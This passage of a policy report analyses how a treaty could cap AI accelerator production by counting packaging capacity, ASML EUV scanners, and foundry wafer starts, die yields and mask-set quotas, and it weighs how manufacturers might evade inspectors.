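Outsiders know less about which customer gets the output. JP Morgan estimated that Broadcom's customers used 70,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024 and 96,000 in 2025. Epoch gives 51,000 and 81,000 for Google's TPUs, which Broadcom helps make. JP Morgan's figures may include Broadcom's work for other companies, such as Meta, but the bank does not publish its method, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap this explains.

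Close agreement between estimates can also be misleading when they share a source. Epoch took some of its CoWoS capacity figures from SemiWiki, an industry website, and then checked its results for AMD and Google partly against SemiWiki's estimates. The two sets match well but are not fully independent.

Estimates based on revenue also go wrong when prices change. TSMC's sales in the third quarter of 2026 were $46.7 billion, and 3 nm chips brought in 33 percent of its wafer revenue, according to Dünya's *TSMC kârda rekor kırdı*. At $20,000 a wafer, that would be as many as 770,000 wafers. TrendForce reported a capacity of 160,000 to 175,000 a month in the second quarter, or about half a million a quarter. Some of TSMC's sales come from services other than wafers, so 770,000 is too high, but the remaining gap suggests that prices had risen well above $20,000 or that capacity had grown faster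 than reported.

All of these estimates start from figures that companies publish for investors. A manufacturer that wanted to hide accelerators from inspectors could keep the sales out of its accounts, and the estimates would miss them. What outsiders can see today is therefore a poor guide to what they would see once an agreement gave someone a reason to cheat. A manufacturer would find it harder to hide scanners, buildings and stocks of wafers than to hide revenue.

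### Substitutability

The useful measure here is how many years buyers would need to replace most of what a step supplies. Market share is a weak proxy for this, because a supplier with 90 percent of a market may have a competitor that could expand quickly or one that would need a decade.

Akimitsu argues that his indices identify real bottlenecks because each covers a single step for which buyers have no substitute. This argument is least convincing for packaging. His 90 percent is TSMC's share of CoWoS-type packaging, and Chiam and colleagues describe several alternatives to TSMC. ASE and Amkor, two outside packaging companies, have taken on CoWoS work, and Nvidia turned to Amkor to package H200 chips meant for China. Intel sells a competing technology, EMIB, which Amazon and Google have begun to adopt for their accelerators. An agreement that covered only TSMC's packaging plants would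 push orders toward ASE, Amkor and Intel.

A sole supplier today may have rivals in five years. Samsung has entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain and won orders for two generations of Tesla's AI chips, though Tesla is also having TSMC make them. The US government supports Intel as an alternative to TSMC. Chiam and colleagues expect shortages to send more customers to Samsung and Intel.

New capacity takes long enough to give inspectors some warning. TSMC had finished the building for its second Arizona plant by October 2026 but did not expect production there until the third quarter of 2027. Another 3 nm plant, which it had just announced for Tainan, Taiwan, should start production in the first half of 2028. TSMC is the most experienced foundry in the world, so a newcomer would need longer.

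### How the answers change over time

The 11 percent figure for wafers was already out of date in 2026. Phones and PCs had used most of TSMC's 3 nm capacity until Nvidia's Rubin, Google's newer TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 moved to it. Chiam and colleagues expected AI to take just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. Their figures include the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI servers, so the share for accelerators alone would be lower. They also exclude 5 nm, which Epoch includes.

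On those forecasts, halving 3 nm output would leave AI with at most 83% of the 3 nm output it would otherwise use in 2026, and 58% in 2027. The same cap would barely have affected AI in 2025, but by 2027 it could be almost as effective as a cap on HBM. It would have to cover more than 3 nm, though, because designers could return to older processes and accept slower chips, or move on to 2 nm. Blackwell, Nvidia's previous generation, uses a version of 5 nm, and AMD is moving to 2 nm for the main processor dies of its MI400.

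Phone makers are moving to 2 nm too, so AI's share may be lower there at first. But SemiAnalysis projects that Apple, which took nearly all leading-edge output when 3 nm was new, will take less than half at 2 nm. If that is right, AI will take a large part of each new process generation's output much earlier, and wafers will become a better place for a cap.

HBM has less room to become more specific to AI, and packaging may become harder to cover as designers use more suppliers. Negotiators who chose an enforcement point from 2025 data alone would probably overrate packaging and underrate wafers for the 2030s.

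### Whether to keep production concentrated

Governments influence how quickly production spreads. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that they should treat today's concentrated supply chain as a "governance asset" and preserve it. Barnett, who helped write the MIRI draft, reasons that such an agreement would need fewer inspectors if production stayed in a few places. He thinks governments would find it difficult to reverse the spread if many countries became able to make accelerators.

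Barnett recommends export controls on chipmaking equipment. At a minimum, he would let the equipment spread only to jurisdictions likely to accept inspections later. He thinks keeping chip production concentrated is easier than finding accelerators that companies have already sold. A new way of making chips without huge factories could end that concentration, but he does not expect one soon.

Akimitsu sees the same concentration as a strategic vulnerability, because one earthquake, war or hostile government could cut off an input made nowhere else. He wants industrial policy to build capacity in other places. Governments have strong reasons to agree, whatever they think about AI, since a shortage would also hurt their car and phone makers.

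The two aims conflict less when new plants open in countries that would join an agreement anyway. TSMC's plants in Arizona make the world less dependent on Taiwan and would come under US law, so they would pass Barnett's minimum test, though they would add sites to inspect. Even a small plant in a country that refused inspectors would be much worse for an agreement.

A cap would itself tend to make chip production less concentrated. It would keep accelerators scarce and expensive, and scarcity is already leading TSMC's customers to turn to Samsung and Intel. A government outside the agreement would also have reason to build its own plants, and high prices would help pay for them. Controls on chipmaking equipment would therefore have to become stricter as the cap tightened.

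## EUV lithography machines

Controls on chipmaking equipment would probably begin with EUV scanners. ASML delivers only a few dozen of these machines a year, so they are far easier to count than chips. Estimating how many accelerators they could make is harder, because they are also used to make phone processors and memory.

### What the machine does and why only ASML sells it

The Rayleigh criterion gives the smallest feature a scanner can print:

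CD = k₁ × λ ÷ NA

The width of the smallest feature a lithography machine can print, called the critical dimension (CD), is CD = k₁λ/NA. Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and k₁ covers what else a chipmaker can tune, such as how the light falls on the mask. The best deep-ultraviolet machines, called immersion scanners because they keep a film of water between lens and wafer, use 193 nm light at an NA of 1.35 and print features of about 43 nm if k₁ is 0.3. At the same k₁, ASML's standard EUV scanner, with 13.5 nm light and an NA of 0.33, reaches about 12 nm, and its newer High-NA model, with an NA of 0.55, reaches about 7 nm.

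Immersion scanners can get below 43 nm if the chipmaker splits a layer over several masks and exposes the wafer once for each. This is called multiple patterning, and it adds masks, process steps and chances for error. EUV can often print the same layer in one exposure, which ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 presents as EUV's main selling point.

Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirrors lose about 30 percent of the light at each reflection, which leaves less than 3 percent after ten, so the machine needs a very strong light source. It makes the light by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser tens of thousands of times a second. ASML says its latest light source builds on 25 years of engineering, and it relies on the German firm Carl Zeiss SMT for the optics. The Japanese firms Nikon and Canon, which compete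 with ASML in older types of scanner, gave up on EUV.

A newcomer would also have to replace a network of about 900 suppliers of parts and modules. ASML took almost ten years to develop High-NA machines, although it already knew how to build EUV machines. Barnett notes that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature, and Chinese EUV research faces the same obstacles.

### How many machines there are, and where

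ASML sold roughly 300 EUV machines from 2018, when it shipped its first one for mass production, through the end of 2025. In 2025 it sold 44 standard machines, according to the newsletter callsheetdaily's *ASML Q1'26 Conference Call Notes* (2026), and four High-NA machines. Few EUV machines have probably been scrapped, since about 95 percent of all the systems ASML has sold in 30 years are still in use.

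Production is growing fast. In April 2026 ASML planned at least 60 standard EUV machines for the year and at least 80 for 2027. By July, ASML (2026) had raised the 2026 figure to about 65, planned 30 percent more for 2027 and was studying another 30 percent for 2028. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* (2026) turned those percentages into machines:

| Year | Standard EUV scanners | Immersion scanners |
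|---|---|---|
| 2026 | about 65 | about 130 |
| 2027, planned | about 85 | about 170 |
| 2028, under study | about 110 | about 220 |

If ASML keeps to this schedule, the number of EUV scanners in the world will pass 360 at the end of 2026 and reach about 555 at the end of 2028. In October the company said this would not meet demand, and began looking for ways to build more scanners in 2028.

The main owners of EUV machines are TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SK Hynix and Micron, all of which heise online's *Lithography systems* lists as ASML customers. Public regional sales figures combine all types of machine. In the third quarter of 2026, Taiwan accounted for 32 percent of ASML's equipment sales, South Korea 31, China 23 and the United States 13, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). China's share is all older types, so Taiwan, South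 Korea and the United States must receive nearly all the EUV machines. ASML sold 17 EUV machines that quarter for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each.

### From scanners to a ceiling on accelerators

A scanner's speed limits the number of wafers it can process. An advanced wafer passes through EUV scanners many times, once for each exposure, so

wafers per year = (wafers per hour × hours in the year × uptime) ÷ EUV exposures per wafer

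The current standard model, the NXE:3800E, handles 220 wafers an hour at full specification. (ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, gives 230 in the same annual report.) Analysts' counts for versions of TSMC's 3 nm process run from about 19 to 25 EUV exposures. With 20 exposures and an assumed uptime of 80 percent, one machine could process

220 × 8,760 × 0.8 ÷ 20 ≈ 77,000 wafers a year

Both assumptions move the result a good deal.

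| EUV exposures per wafer | Wafers a year at 60% uptime | Wafers a year at 80% uptime |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 77,000 | 103,000 |
| 20 | 58,000 | 77,000 |
| 25 | 46,000 | 62,000 |

At 77,000 wafers a year each, 26 scanners could print TSMC's entire 3 nm target of 165,000 wafers a month. In practice, TSMC needs more. The specified speed assumes a modest dose of light, and chipmakers often use more for the finest patterns, which slows the machine. Scanners also spend time printing test wafers and waiting for other equipment. The formula therefore gives an upper limit, and an inspector who relied on it would overestimate output.

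The limit on accelerators is looser still. About 30 pairs of Rubin dies fit on a wafer, so one scanner could print enough for 2.3 million Rubins a year if every die worked. SemiAnalysis estimates that each wafer reassigned from phone chips would produce about six more Rubins, and at that rate one scanner could supply about 460,000 a year. To hold the world to a million Rubins a year by limiting scanners alone, an agreement would have to leave only two or three of the more than 360 scanners running.

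No government would shut down the EUV scanners that aren't making AI accelerators, because they print processors for phones and PCs, and memory for almost everything. Memory makers accounted for 46 percent of ASML's equipment revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A scanner prints whatever pattern is on the mask, so a factory can switch wafers from phone chips to accelerators without buying another machine, provided both use the same process generation. The switch requires a new set of masks and some months to process the wafers. A cap on scanner capacity would therefore affect other buyers first.

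Upgrades to existing machines also raise the ceiling. The previous model ran at 160 wafers an hour, and ASML has been upgrading later machines in customers' factories to reach 220. A successor, the NXE:3800F, will run at 260, and a light source that ASML has demonstrated should allow about 330 by 2031, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). If ASML could fit that source to machines already in use, a frozen fleet could print 50 percent more wafers than it does at 220 an hour, so a freeze would have to cover upgrades as well as sales.

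Newer processes, however, may need more scanner time per wafer. ASML expects the number of EUV layers to rise at A14 and again at A10, the process generations after 2 nm, according to Futurum's *ASML Q4 FY 2025 Earnings*. High-NA machines would partly offset this increase. They handle only 175 wafers an hour, but one High-NA exposure can replace two or three standard ones. Where it replaces three, one High-NA machine does the work of about 2.4 standard machines (3 × 175 ÷ 220). ASML expects High-NA machines to support mass production from 2027, and Samsung and TSMC committed to using them in the third quarter of 2026. A treaty that counted scanners would need to weight them by speed and type, or chipmakers could add capacity within the limit by replacing standard machines with High-NA ones.

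### What ASML can withhold

ASML can refuse to sell a scanner or withhold upgrades, spare parts, software and visits from its engineers. It cannot count accelerators. Its staff see the scanner, but the number of usable dies depends on yield, and the number of finished chips depends on memory and packaging that ASML has no part in.

Refusing to sell EUV scanners would limit chip production much more effectively than taxing them. A €240 million scanner that printed 77,000 wafers a year for five years would cost about €620 per wafer, compared with a wafer price of around $20,000. Even at half that output, doubling the scanner's price would add well under a tenth to the price of a wafer. Akimitsu likewise argues that the main danger at a supply-chain bottleneck is losing access to the input.

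Withholding service could reduce the output of machines a chipmaker already has. About 10,000 ASML customer-support staff work around the clock to keep its systems running. EUV scanners need more servicing than older types of scanner, partly because tin from the light source gradually fouls the mirror that collects the light. Technicians also have to replace parts regularly. No chipmaker is known to have run EUV scanners for long without ASML's help, so any estimate of how fast output would fall is a guess.

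An owner cut off from service could keep its scanners running longer by stockpiling parts before the dispute, taking some scanners apart to repair others, and training its own technicians. If a fifth of its working scanners became unusable each year, it would still have about half of them after three years and could reserve those for accelerators. The cut-off would then reduce phone chip production long before it reduced AI chip production.

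ASML's experience with the PAS 5500, a scanner introduced in the early 1990s, suggests that support matters a lot over longer periods. Nearly all of these machines still work, and ASML wants to keep them running until at least 2035. To do so, it has had to redesign electronics that suppliers no longer make and recover knowledge that left with retiring engineers, partly by reverse engineering. An EUV machine's owner, if cut off from ASML, would have to do the same work on a far more complicated machine without the original designers.

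### Tracking where scanners are and how much they print

An EUV scanner is about the size of a bus and weighs well over 100 tonnes. It needs a cleanroom, a large power supply and a long installation by specialists, so a company could hardly move one in secret and have it working again within days. An agreement could start with a register based on ASML's records of where it delivered each machine, and inspectors could check each entry with seals, cameras and occasional visits.

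Resale is the weak point of such a register. Chipmakers sell machines they no longer need, and ASML refurbishes some of them. ASML sold 25 used systems in the first three quarters of 2026, most or all of them probably older types. That number excludes private sales between chipmakers. EUV scanners will enter this market as factories replace their early models, so a register would have to require notice of every transfer, including sales that bypass ASML.

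Use is harder to monitor, though much of the data probably exists. ASML's software adjusts the scanner for individual exposures and collects measurements from the wafers. In principle, inspectors could read a sealed count of exposures. If a factory declared 5,000 wafers a month with 20 EUV exposures each, the count should be about 100,000. A count of 130,000 would mean the factory had printed undeclared wafers, repeated many failed exposures, or understated the exposures per wafer. Inspectors would need the process records to find out which. They also couldn't tell from the count whether the dies were for phones or accelerators.

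ASML's service business already gives it some indirect information about how heavily customers use their machines. In its 2025 accounts, ASML attributed part of a 26.2 percent rise in service and upgrade sales to heavier use by certain customers. Orders for spare parts could therefore be a rough check on declared output, at least for machines of the same model.

A remote connection to the scanners would give better data and might also allow a shutdown. Press reports in 2024 said ASML could remotely disable TSMC's scanners if China invaded Taiwan, but gave few technical details. A government that hosted scanners might object to a foreign off switch in its chip industry, and chipmakers guard their process data closely. A sealed counter that inspectors read on site would reveal less and be easier to accept.

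### Export rules today

Current lithography rules deny machines to particular buyers, mainly in China. In 2021 Khan recommended that the United States and its allies refuse China both EUV and advanced immersion scanners unless there was a special reason to allow a sale. The Dutch government has never let ASML deliver an EUV scanner to China, and it now requires the company to get a licence to export advanced immersion scanners.

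The Netherlands extended its licence requirement to some measuring and inspection equipment on 15 January 2025. In November 2025 the European Union added certain Dutch controls to its own list, so every member state must now require licences for exporting the equipment they cover from the EU. ASML's immersion scanners already needed a Dutch licence, so the EU listing did not affect them. The requirement does not apply to sales within the EU, including those to Intel's plant in Ireland, which makes chips with EUV.

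American rules affect ASML because it uses American technology and makes its EUV light sources in California. The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of organizations that suppliers need a licence to sell to. Since October 2022 Americans have also needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, whether with goods or services. In late 2025 the department announced an Affiliates Rule to extend the Entity List to companies at least 50 percent owned by listed ones. It then suspended the rule until 10 November 2026 as part of a trade agreement with China. ASML expected the rule to affect only a few of its business partners.

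China can also apply pressure. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, including those used in products made abroad, and ASML's machines contain rare-earth magnets. China suspended those restrictions until the same date. ASML had been preparing since early 2024 and reported no material effect on customers, but its monopoly doesn't protect it from retaliation.

None of these rules limits how many scanners ASML may sell to Taiwan, South Korea or the United States. Dutch officials could probably administer such a limit through the licensing system, since they already handle applications for individual exports. The Netherlands would need a new legal basis for refusing machines to friendly countries, and ASML would lose expected sales.

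### The case for starting with scanners

An agreement covering EUV machines could begin with very few participants. ASML would have to report its sales, and the Dutch government would have to enforce the limits. Inspectors would check about 65 new machines a year instead of millions of chips. A limit on sales would also make it harder for a country to build a separate supply chain, a possibility that worries Scher and colleagues.

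Scanner orders also give early warning, because an unusual order would be visible years before the factory could make a chip. ASML's customers expect shortages through at least 2028, and some have asked about delivery in 2029 and 2030, according to International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). The shortage would limit stockpiling before an expected treaty, because chipmakers could compete for ASML's planned output but ASML could not quickly build many more machines.

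Capping deliveries early would matter because each new machine adds capacity that may last for decades. If ASML stopped deliveries at the end of 2026, the world would have about 360 EUV scanners at the end of 2028 instead of 555, or 35 percent fewer. The loss in capacity would be greater because the newest machines are the fastest.

### The case against

The same calculation shows that such a stop would work slowly, because it would not reduce current production. Machines delivered shortly before the stop would still be entering service, and wafers take up to six months to become finished chips. Chipmakers could also switch existing capacity to accelerators, as TSMC is already doing at 3 nm. A government that wanted fewer accelerators within a year would have to act at another production step or shut down scanners already running.

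Chipmakers can partly get around the control by using older immersion scanners and multiple patterning for some of the layers that EUV would print. Chinese firms already make advanced chips this way. Immersion scanners are far more widespread than EUV machines. China bought 41 percent of the lithography systems ASML sold in 2024 and 33 percent in 2025, by number of machines, according to Tom's Hardware (2026).

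An agreement could limit immersion scanners too. At 2026 rates, inspectors would have to track about 195 new machines a year instead of 65, plus a much larger number already in factories. Nikon also sells immersion scanners, so the Japanese government would have to take part. Most of these machines print chips unrelated to AI, and a tight limit would cause shortages in cars and household electronics well before it stopped anyone from making accelerators. Negotiators would do better to register immersion scanners, restrict sales to countries outside the agreement, and apply any numerical limit only to EUV machines.

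## Leading-edge foundries

The foundry is the earliest place where anyone could count accelerator dies. Before fabrication, the accelerator is only a design file, and the scanners and blank wafers could be used for any chip. The foundry knows whose chips it prints because it makes each wafer to a customer's design and charges for it. Inspectors can't learn this from an EUV scanner's exposure count.

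### What a foundry records

A foundry identifies each product by its mask set, the full set of plates used to print one design. For the newest processes, a mask set has dozens of plates and costs tens of millions of dollars. The customer then orders a number of wafer starts, meaning blank wafers that enter production. Wafers usually move through the factory in lots of 25. Each wafer has its own code, and the factory's software logs every machine it goes through.

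The probe test at the end of wafer fabrication produces a die map, a grid showing each die's position on the wafer and its test result. Some foundry customers have this test done by other companies. King Yuan, for example, tests chips for Nvidia. An agreement would therefore have to cover testing companies' records as well.

Foundries keep these records so that engineers can trace a cluster of faulty dies back to one machine and customers can check their bills. A manager who wanted to hide accelerator wafers would therefore need a false set of records for inspectors and a true one for the many engineers who run the factory. Scher and Thiergart expect staff interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for checking claims about chip production, and keeping two sets of records would give staff something concrete to report.

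Counting wafer starts would also give inspectors up to half a year's warning of a large order. A wafer spends months in the factory, and Epoch AI assumes that about ten weeks then pass before the accelerators made from it are sold.

### From wafers to dies

Nvidia's H100 has a single logic die of 814 mm². A common approximation for the number of dies on a wafer is

dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4S − πd ÷ √(2S)

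where d is the wafer's diameter and S the area of the die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die, and the second removes the dies that the round edge cuts off. For a 300 mm wafer the result is 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63. Epoch AI leaves out the outermost 3 mm of the wafer, which lowers the answer to about 60. Inspectors wouldn't need to settle this, because every wafer from one mask set normally has the same layout and they could count the positions on a single wafer.

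The number of working dies is much harder to establish. At a yield of 70 percent, 44 of the 63 dies work. Epoch AI puts typical yields for advanced processes between 50 and 85 percent, with large dies at the lower end.

| Yield | Working dies per wafer | Working dies from 10,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32 | 315,000 |
| 65% | 41 | 409,500 |
| 70% | 44 | 441,000 |
| 75% | 47 | 472,500 |
| 85% | 54 | 535,500 |

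At a yield of 70 percent, an error of five percentage points changes the total number of working dies by about 7 percent, or 31,500 dies on 10,000 wafers. An inspector who knew the exact number of wafers but had only Epoch AI's range for the yield could be wrong by more than 200,000 dies.

Public statements about yield are little help without the size of the die. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in November 2026 that yields on 18A, the company's most advanced process, had reached roughly 70 percent, according to ABC Money's *Intel Lands First External Customer for Its 18A Chips* (2026). If Tan's figure referred to a 1 cm² chip and counted only defect-free dies, then under the random-defect model only about 5 percent of 814 mm² dies would be defect-free.

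Inspectors could check a declared yield against the yield of other chips from the same production line, since defects affect them all, but the check is weak. In the same model, a 70 percent yield for the H100-sized die corresponds to 95.7 percent for a 1 cm² phone chip, and 65 percent corresponds to 94.8 percent. A foundry could therefore understate its accelerator yield by five percentage points, and the phone-chip yield implied by that figure would be less than one point below the actual yield.

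### Good, partly working and rejected dies

Many dies are partly defective but still usable. The H100's die has 144 blocks of arithmetic units, of which Nvidia's main version of the chip uses 132 and the plug-in card version uses 114. A die that fails the test for the main version can still be used in the card version, which is also a powerful accelerator, so a count of only top-grade dies would miss it.

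The records therefore need an entry for every die on each wafer, showing whether it was sold as the full product, sold as a lesser product (with the number of working blocks), or rejected. An H100 wafer holds 63 dies, so the entries for 10,000 wafers should add up to 630,000.

The rejects have to be recorded too, because they are the best evidence of whether a foundry is listing good dies as faulty. Suppose the true yield is 70 percent and the foundry declares 65. Five of every 35 dies listed as faulty would then work. If inspectors retested 20 rejects chosen at random, they would find at least one good die about 95 percent of the time. To detect a yield understated by one percentage point with the same confidence, they would need to test about 90. The foundry could remove the good dies before inspection, but there would then be too few rejects unless it replaced them with faulty dies from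 other wafers.

To let inspectors sample rejected dies, the foundry or testing company would have to keep them until the inspection. The inspectors would also need test software from the chip's designer, such as Nvidia or AMD. Somebody would have to guard the stored dies, because many of them are usable. After sampling, inspectors could watch the operator crush the rest.

### Where such dies can be made

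Three companies run leading-edge foundries outside China, and Tesla and SpaceX want to add a fourth operator with their Terafab project in Texas.

| Company | Place | Process | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Tainan, Taiwan | 5 nm and 3 nm | In production, with more 3 nm capacity planned |
| TSMC | Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, Taiwan | 2 nm | In production |
| TSMC | Arizona | 4 nm, then 3 nm | First plant in production, second due in the third quarter of 2027 |
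| TSMC | Japan | 3 nm | Planned |
| TSMC | Brazos County, Texas | 2 nm or newer | Proposed, for 2031 |
| Samsung | Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek, South Korea | 5 nm to 2 nm | In production |
| Samsung | Taylor, Texas | 2 nm | First plant due in volume production in 2027, second in 2030 |
| Intel | Arizona | 18A | One plant increasing output, another installing equipment |
| Intel | Oregon | 18A and Intel 3 | In production |
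| Intel | Ireland | Intel 3 | In production, with an expansion due by the end of 2027 |
| Intel | Ohio | Undecided | Under construction |
| Tesla and SpaceX | Grimes County, Texas | Intel's 14A | Early site work |

吳紹瑜's *台積電法說會重點一次看！* (2026), a Taiwanese report on TSMC's October earnings call, is the source for the company's 2 nm sites and its plans for Japan. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) puts TSMC's construction programme at nearly 20 plants, some for packaging. That figure fits TSMC's own breakdown by region better than the figure of nearly 25 projects in one Chinese report.

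The Texas proposal is far from certain. TSMC has applied for a limit on school property taxes there but has not committed to buying the land, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*. By 2031, the company expects to have been making chips on A14, the generation after 2 nm, for about three years.

Samsung's first plant in Taylor, Texas, shows how foundry schedules can slip. Construction began in 2022 for production in 2024, but trial runs may start only in December 2026, according to World Journal's *三星德州晶片廠據傳最快12月試產 二號廠也將動工*. The plant is to make AI6 chips for Tesla. *삼성전자, 美 테일러 2공장 내달 착공…1.5배 키워 '2나노 승부'* describes the second plant as about one and a half times as large. The second plant reportedly already has orders from AMD and Nvidia for base dies, the bottom layer of an HBM stack. An inspector who sorted wafers only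 by customer would mistake these base dies for accelerators.

Intel's list changes because the company moves capacity around. It cancelled factories in three countries and then ran short of space, according to *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026). *Intel shifts production capacity from consumer to server CPUs* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the company now plans to switch some lines in Oregon from 18A, meant for PC processors, to the older Intel 3 process for server processors.

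### Terafab

Terafab's plans are the largest and the least certain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032*, Terafab has told equipment makers it wants a million wafers a month, more than 300,000 of them logic and the rest memory. By comparison, TSMC's 2 nm capacity should reach 120,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to *Intel, TSMC и Micron отказали Маску в покупке заводов для производства ИИ-чипов* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by the South Korean outlet The Elec.

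Terafab's announced funding would not pay for its logic target. Tom's Hardware estimates that a 2 nm production line for 20,000 wafers a month costs $25 billion to $35 billion. At that price, Terafab's first phase of $16.8 billion would buy capacity for roughly 10,000 to 13,000 wafers a month. The logic target alone would cost about $375 billion to $525 billion, while Mint's *Elon Musk says TSMC could join Terafab* gives a maximum of $119 billion for the whole project.

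Terafab's schedule is ambitious too. Musk wants a test chip by mid-2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, though he admits this is very uncertain. The construction period in the project's county permits began only on 1 December 2026, according to KXXV's *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance*, while NTN24's *¿Qué es Terafab?* dates the first works to October. TSMC, with decades of experience, allows about four years from the start of construction in Texas to commercial production. Negotiators in 2026 could reasonably leave Terafab out of their output estimates for the next few years, but they should make sure the agreement's rules would apply to it.

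### More plants, one set of books

The table lists nine sites that already make advanced logic wafers and five that may start. The number of sites matters less if the same company keeps their records. Analysts often credit TSMC with about 90 percent of the world's advanced logic capacity, and Epoch AI uses a range of 85 to 95 percent. TSMC could report wafer starts by mask set for Tainan and Arizona in the same format and from the same order system. If it moved an Nvidia order from one site to the other, the company total would stay the same.

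Each new plant still adds work, because inspectors must check the central records against what happens on the factory floor. They could compare the number of blank wafers delivered to a plant with the number it starts processing, and both with the scanners' exposure counts. If a plant opened in a new country, they would also need permission from that country's government, which could stop the company from sharing local data.

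Orders split between foundries are harder to follow. Tesla uses both TSMC and Samsung for its AI chips, and each foundry needs its own mask set because their processes differ. Neither foundry can see the total, so inspectors would have to add the two foundries' counts together under the designer's name.

Terafab could also weaken the records if Musk's companies run it themselves, as he says they will. The operator would then also be the customer, since the chips are for Tesla and SpaceX. Normally a foundry and a designer each have a record of the same order, and one has paid the other for it. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, insists that any factory TSMC shares with the project "has got to be run by TSMC", as Asianet Newsable reports, and in that case the new plant would use TSMC's record-keeping. The plan is also to put memory, packaging and testing in the same complex, which would leave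 few outside suppliers whose books inspectors could compare.

### A quota for each mask set

A foundry could enforce a cap by limiting the number of wafers it starts with each accelerator mask set. The designer would register the design, and an international body would assign it a quota. A quota in chips can be converted into wafers by dividing it by the number of chips each wafer yields, as Epoch AI does to estimate wafer demand.

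Suppose the quota is a million H100-sized chips a year, 70 percent of dies work, and 97 percent of packages succeed, the middle of Epoch AI's range for the simpler kind of CoWoS. At 63 dies per wafer, the foundry may then start about 23,400 wafers a year (1,000,000 ÷ (63 × 0.70 × 0.97)), or 1,950 a month.

If the yield rose from 70 to 80 percent, the same wafers would produce 14 percent more chips. The quota should therefore limit wafer starts in advance and working dies afterwards, and any surplus should be destroyed or deducted from the following year's quota. Otherwise, foundries and designers would have a strong reason to understate their expected yield when the body set the quota.

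Designers revise their chips, and each revision needs at least some new masks. The quota would have to cover the whole product family, or Nvidia could ask for a new allowance with each revision. Foundries also sometimes hold partly finished wafers until a customer needs them. These wafers should count toward the quota when production starts, because the foundry could finish them much faster than new ones.

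Inspectors could enforce a quota physically by locking up the masks for a few critical layers when it ran out, which would stop production of that design. The foundry could make replacements from its files, so inspectors would have to watch the mask shop too. TSMC plans to put a mask shop inside its Texas factory.

A cap on all advanced wafers is simpler to check, since inspectors only have to count wafers, but it covers most of what a foundry sells. In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC earned 79 percent of its wafer revenue from processes of 7 nm and below, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣*. Of those 79 points, 7 nm accounted for 10, 5 nm for 28, 3 nm for 33 and 2 nm for 8. Excluding 7 nm from the cap would leave room for accelerators like Nvidia's A100, which used that generation, but including it would limit many chips unrelated to AI. AI companies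 could also keep their supply through a large cut by outbidding other buyers.

With quotas by mask set, phone and PC makers could use the wafers no longer used for accelerators. But inspectors would have to identify which mask sets are for accelerators, using signs such as the die's size and layout. A designer who registered an accelerator as a networking chip would escape the quota but not a cap on total wafers. Quotas by mask set are the better rule if inspectors can examine the designs, and a cap on total wafers is a fallback if designers refuse to show them.

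### Inspectors and trade secrets

Foundries keep secret the information that inspectors would want. Intel announced its first outside customer for 18A in November 2026 without naming it, and ABC Money notes that the deal may only formalize a relationship with Microsoft that the trade press had reported a year earlier. Wei would not tell investors how far TSMC's price increases reached. If yields leaked, customers could work out a foundry's costs and bargain harder. AMD could learn from wafer starts by mask set how many accelerators Nvidia planned to sell.

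A foundry's most valuable secret is its manufacturing process, and inspectors would need to see little of it. They need wafer counts, die maps and the fate of each die, but not the temperatures, gases and exposure settings that make a 3 nm process work. They could read the records on site and take away only totals. A foundry could also hand over encrypted copies of its daily records, which inspectors would open only for an audit. This would prevent the foundry from rewriting past figures after learning of an inspection.

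Engineers from ASML and other equipment makers already work inside leading-edge foundries, where they maintain the machines under confidentiality agreements. Inspectors also visit commercial chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has an annex on protecting what they learn.

The comparison with equipment makers is imperfect because ASML depends on TSMC's trust for its income, while a treaty inspector might work for a rival government. An agreement between the United States and China would probably give Chinese officials some role in checking TSMC, and SMIC, China's largest foundry, would benefit greatly from seeing TSMC's production lines. Inspectors from third countries would reduce this risk. Scher and Thiergart also regard access as the political obstacle to monitoring. Even so, secrecy is a better reason to limit what inspectors see than to keep them out, because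 the count depends on records that reveal little about how to make a chip.

### What the foundry doesn't know

The greatest weakness of counting at the foundry is that the count covers only the dies. A foundry can be sure that it made 44 good dies on a wafer and still be wrong about who ordered them.

Many orders come through intermediaries, so the company that deals with the foundry may not be the one that will use the accelerators. Broadcom helps make Google's TPUs, and Marvell and Alchip support Amazon's Trainium chips. The final customer is public in these cases, but a dishonest intermediary could claim that the dies were for a harmless product and pass them on. Dies that TSMC made for another company did end up with Huawei. The foundry could ask who the final customer was, but it would be relying on the intermediary's answer.

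The foundry also can't tell from its own records which product a die will become. Nvidia used the H100's design for the H800, a version for China with slower links between chips. Packaging determines how much memory sits beside the processor, and it may happen at another company, perhaps months later if the designer keeps dies in stock.

Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of these dies, does not treat unauthorized exports of AI chips to China as a crime. Its government plans to add advanced chips and AI servers to its list of controlled goods but has given no date. The change would give exporters a legal reason to find out where the chips are going, which a foundry's production records cannot show.

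## Telling AI accelerators from other chips during manufacture

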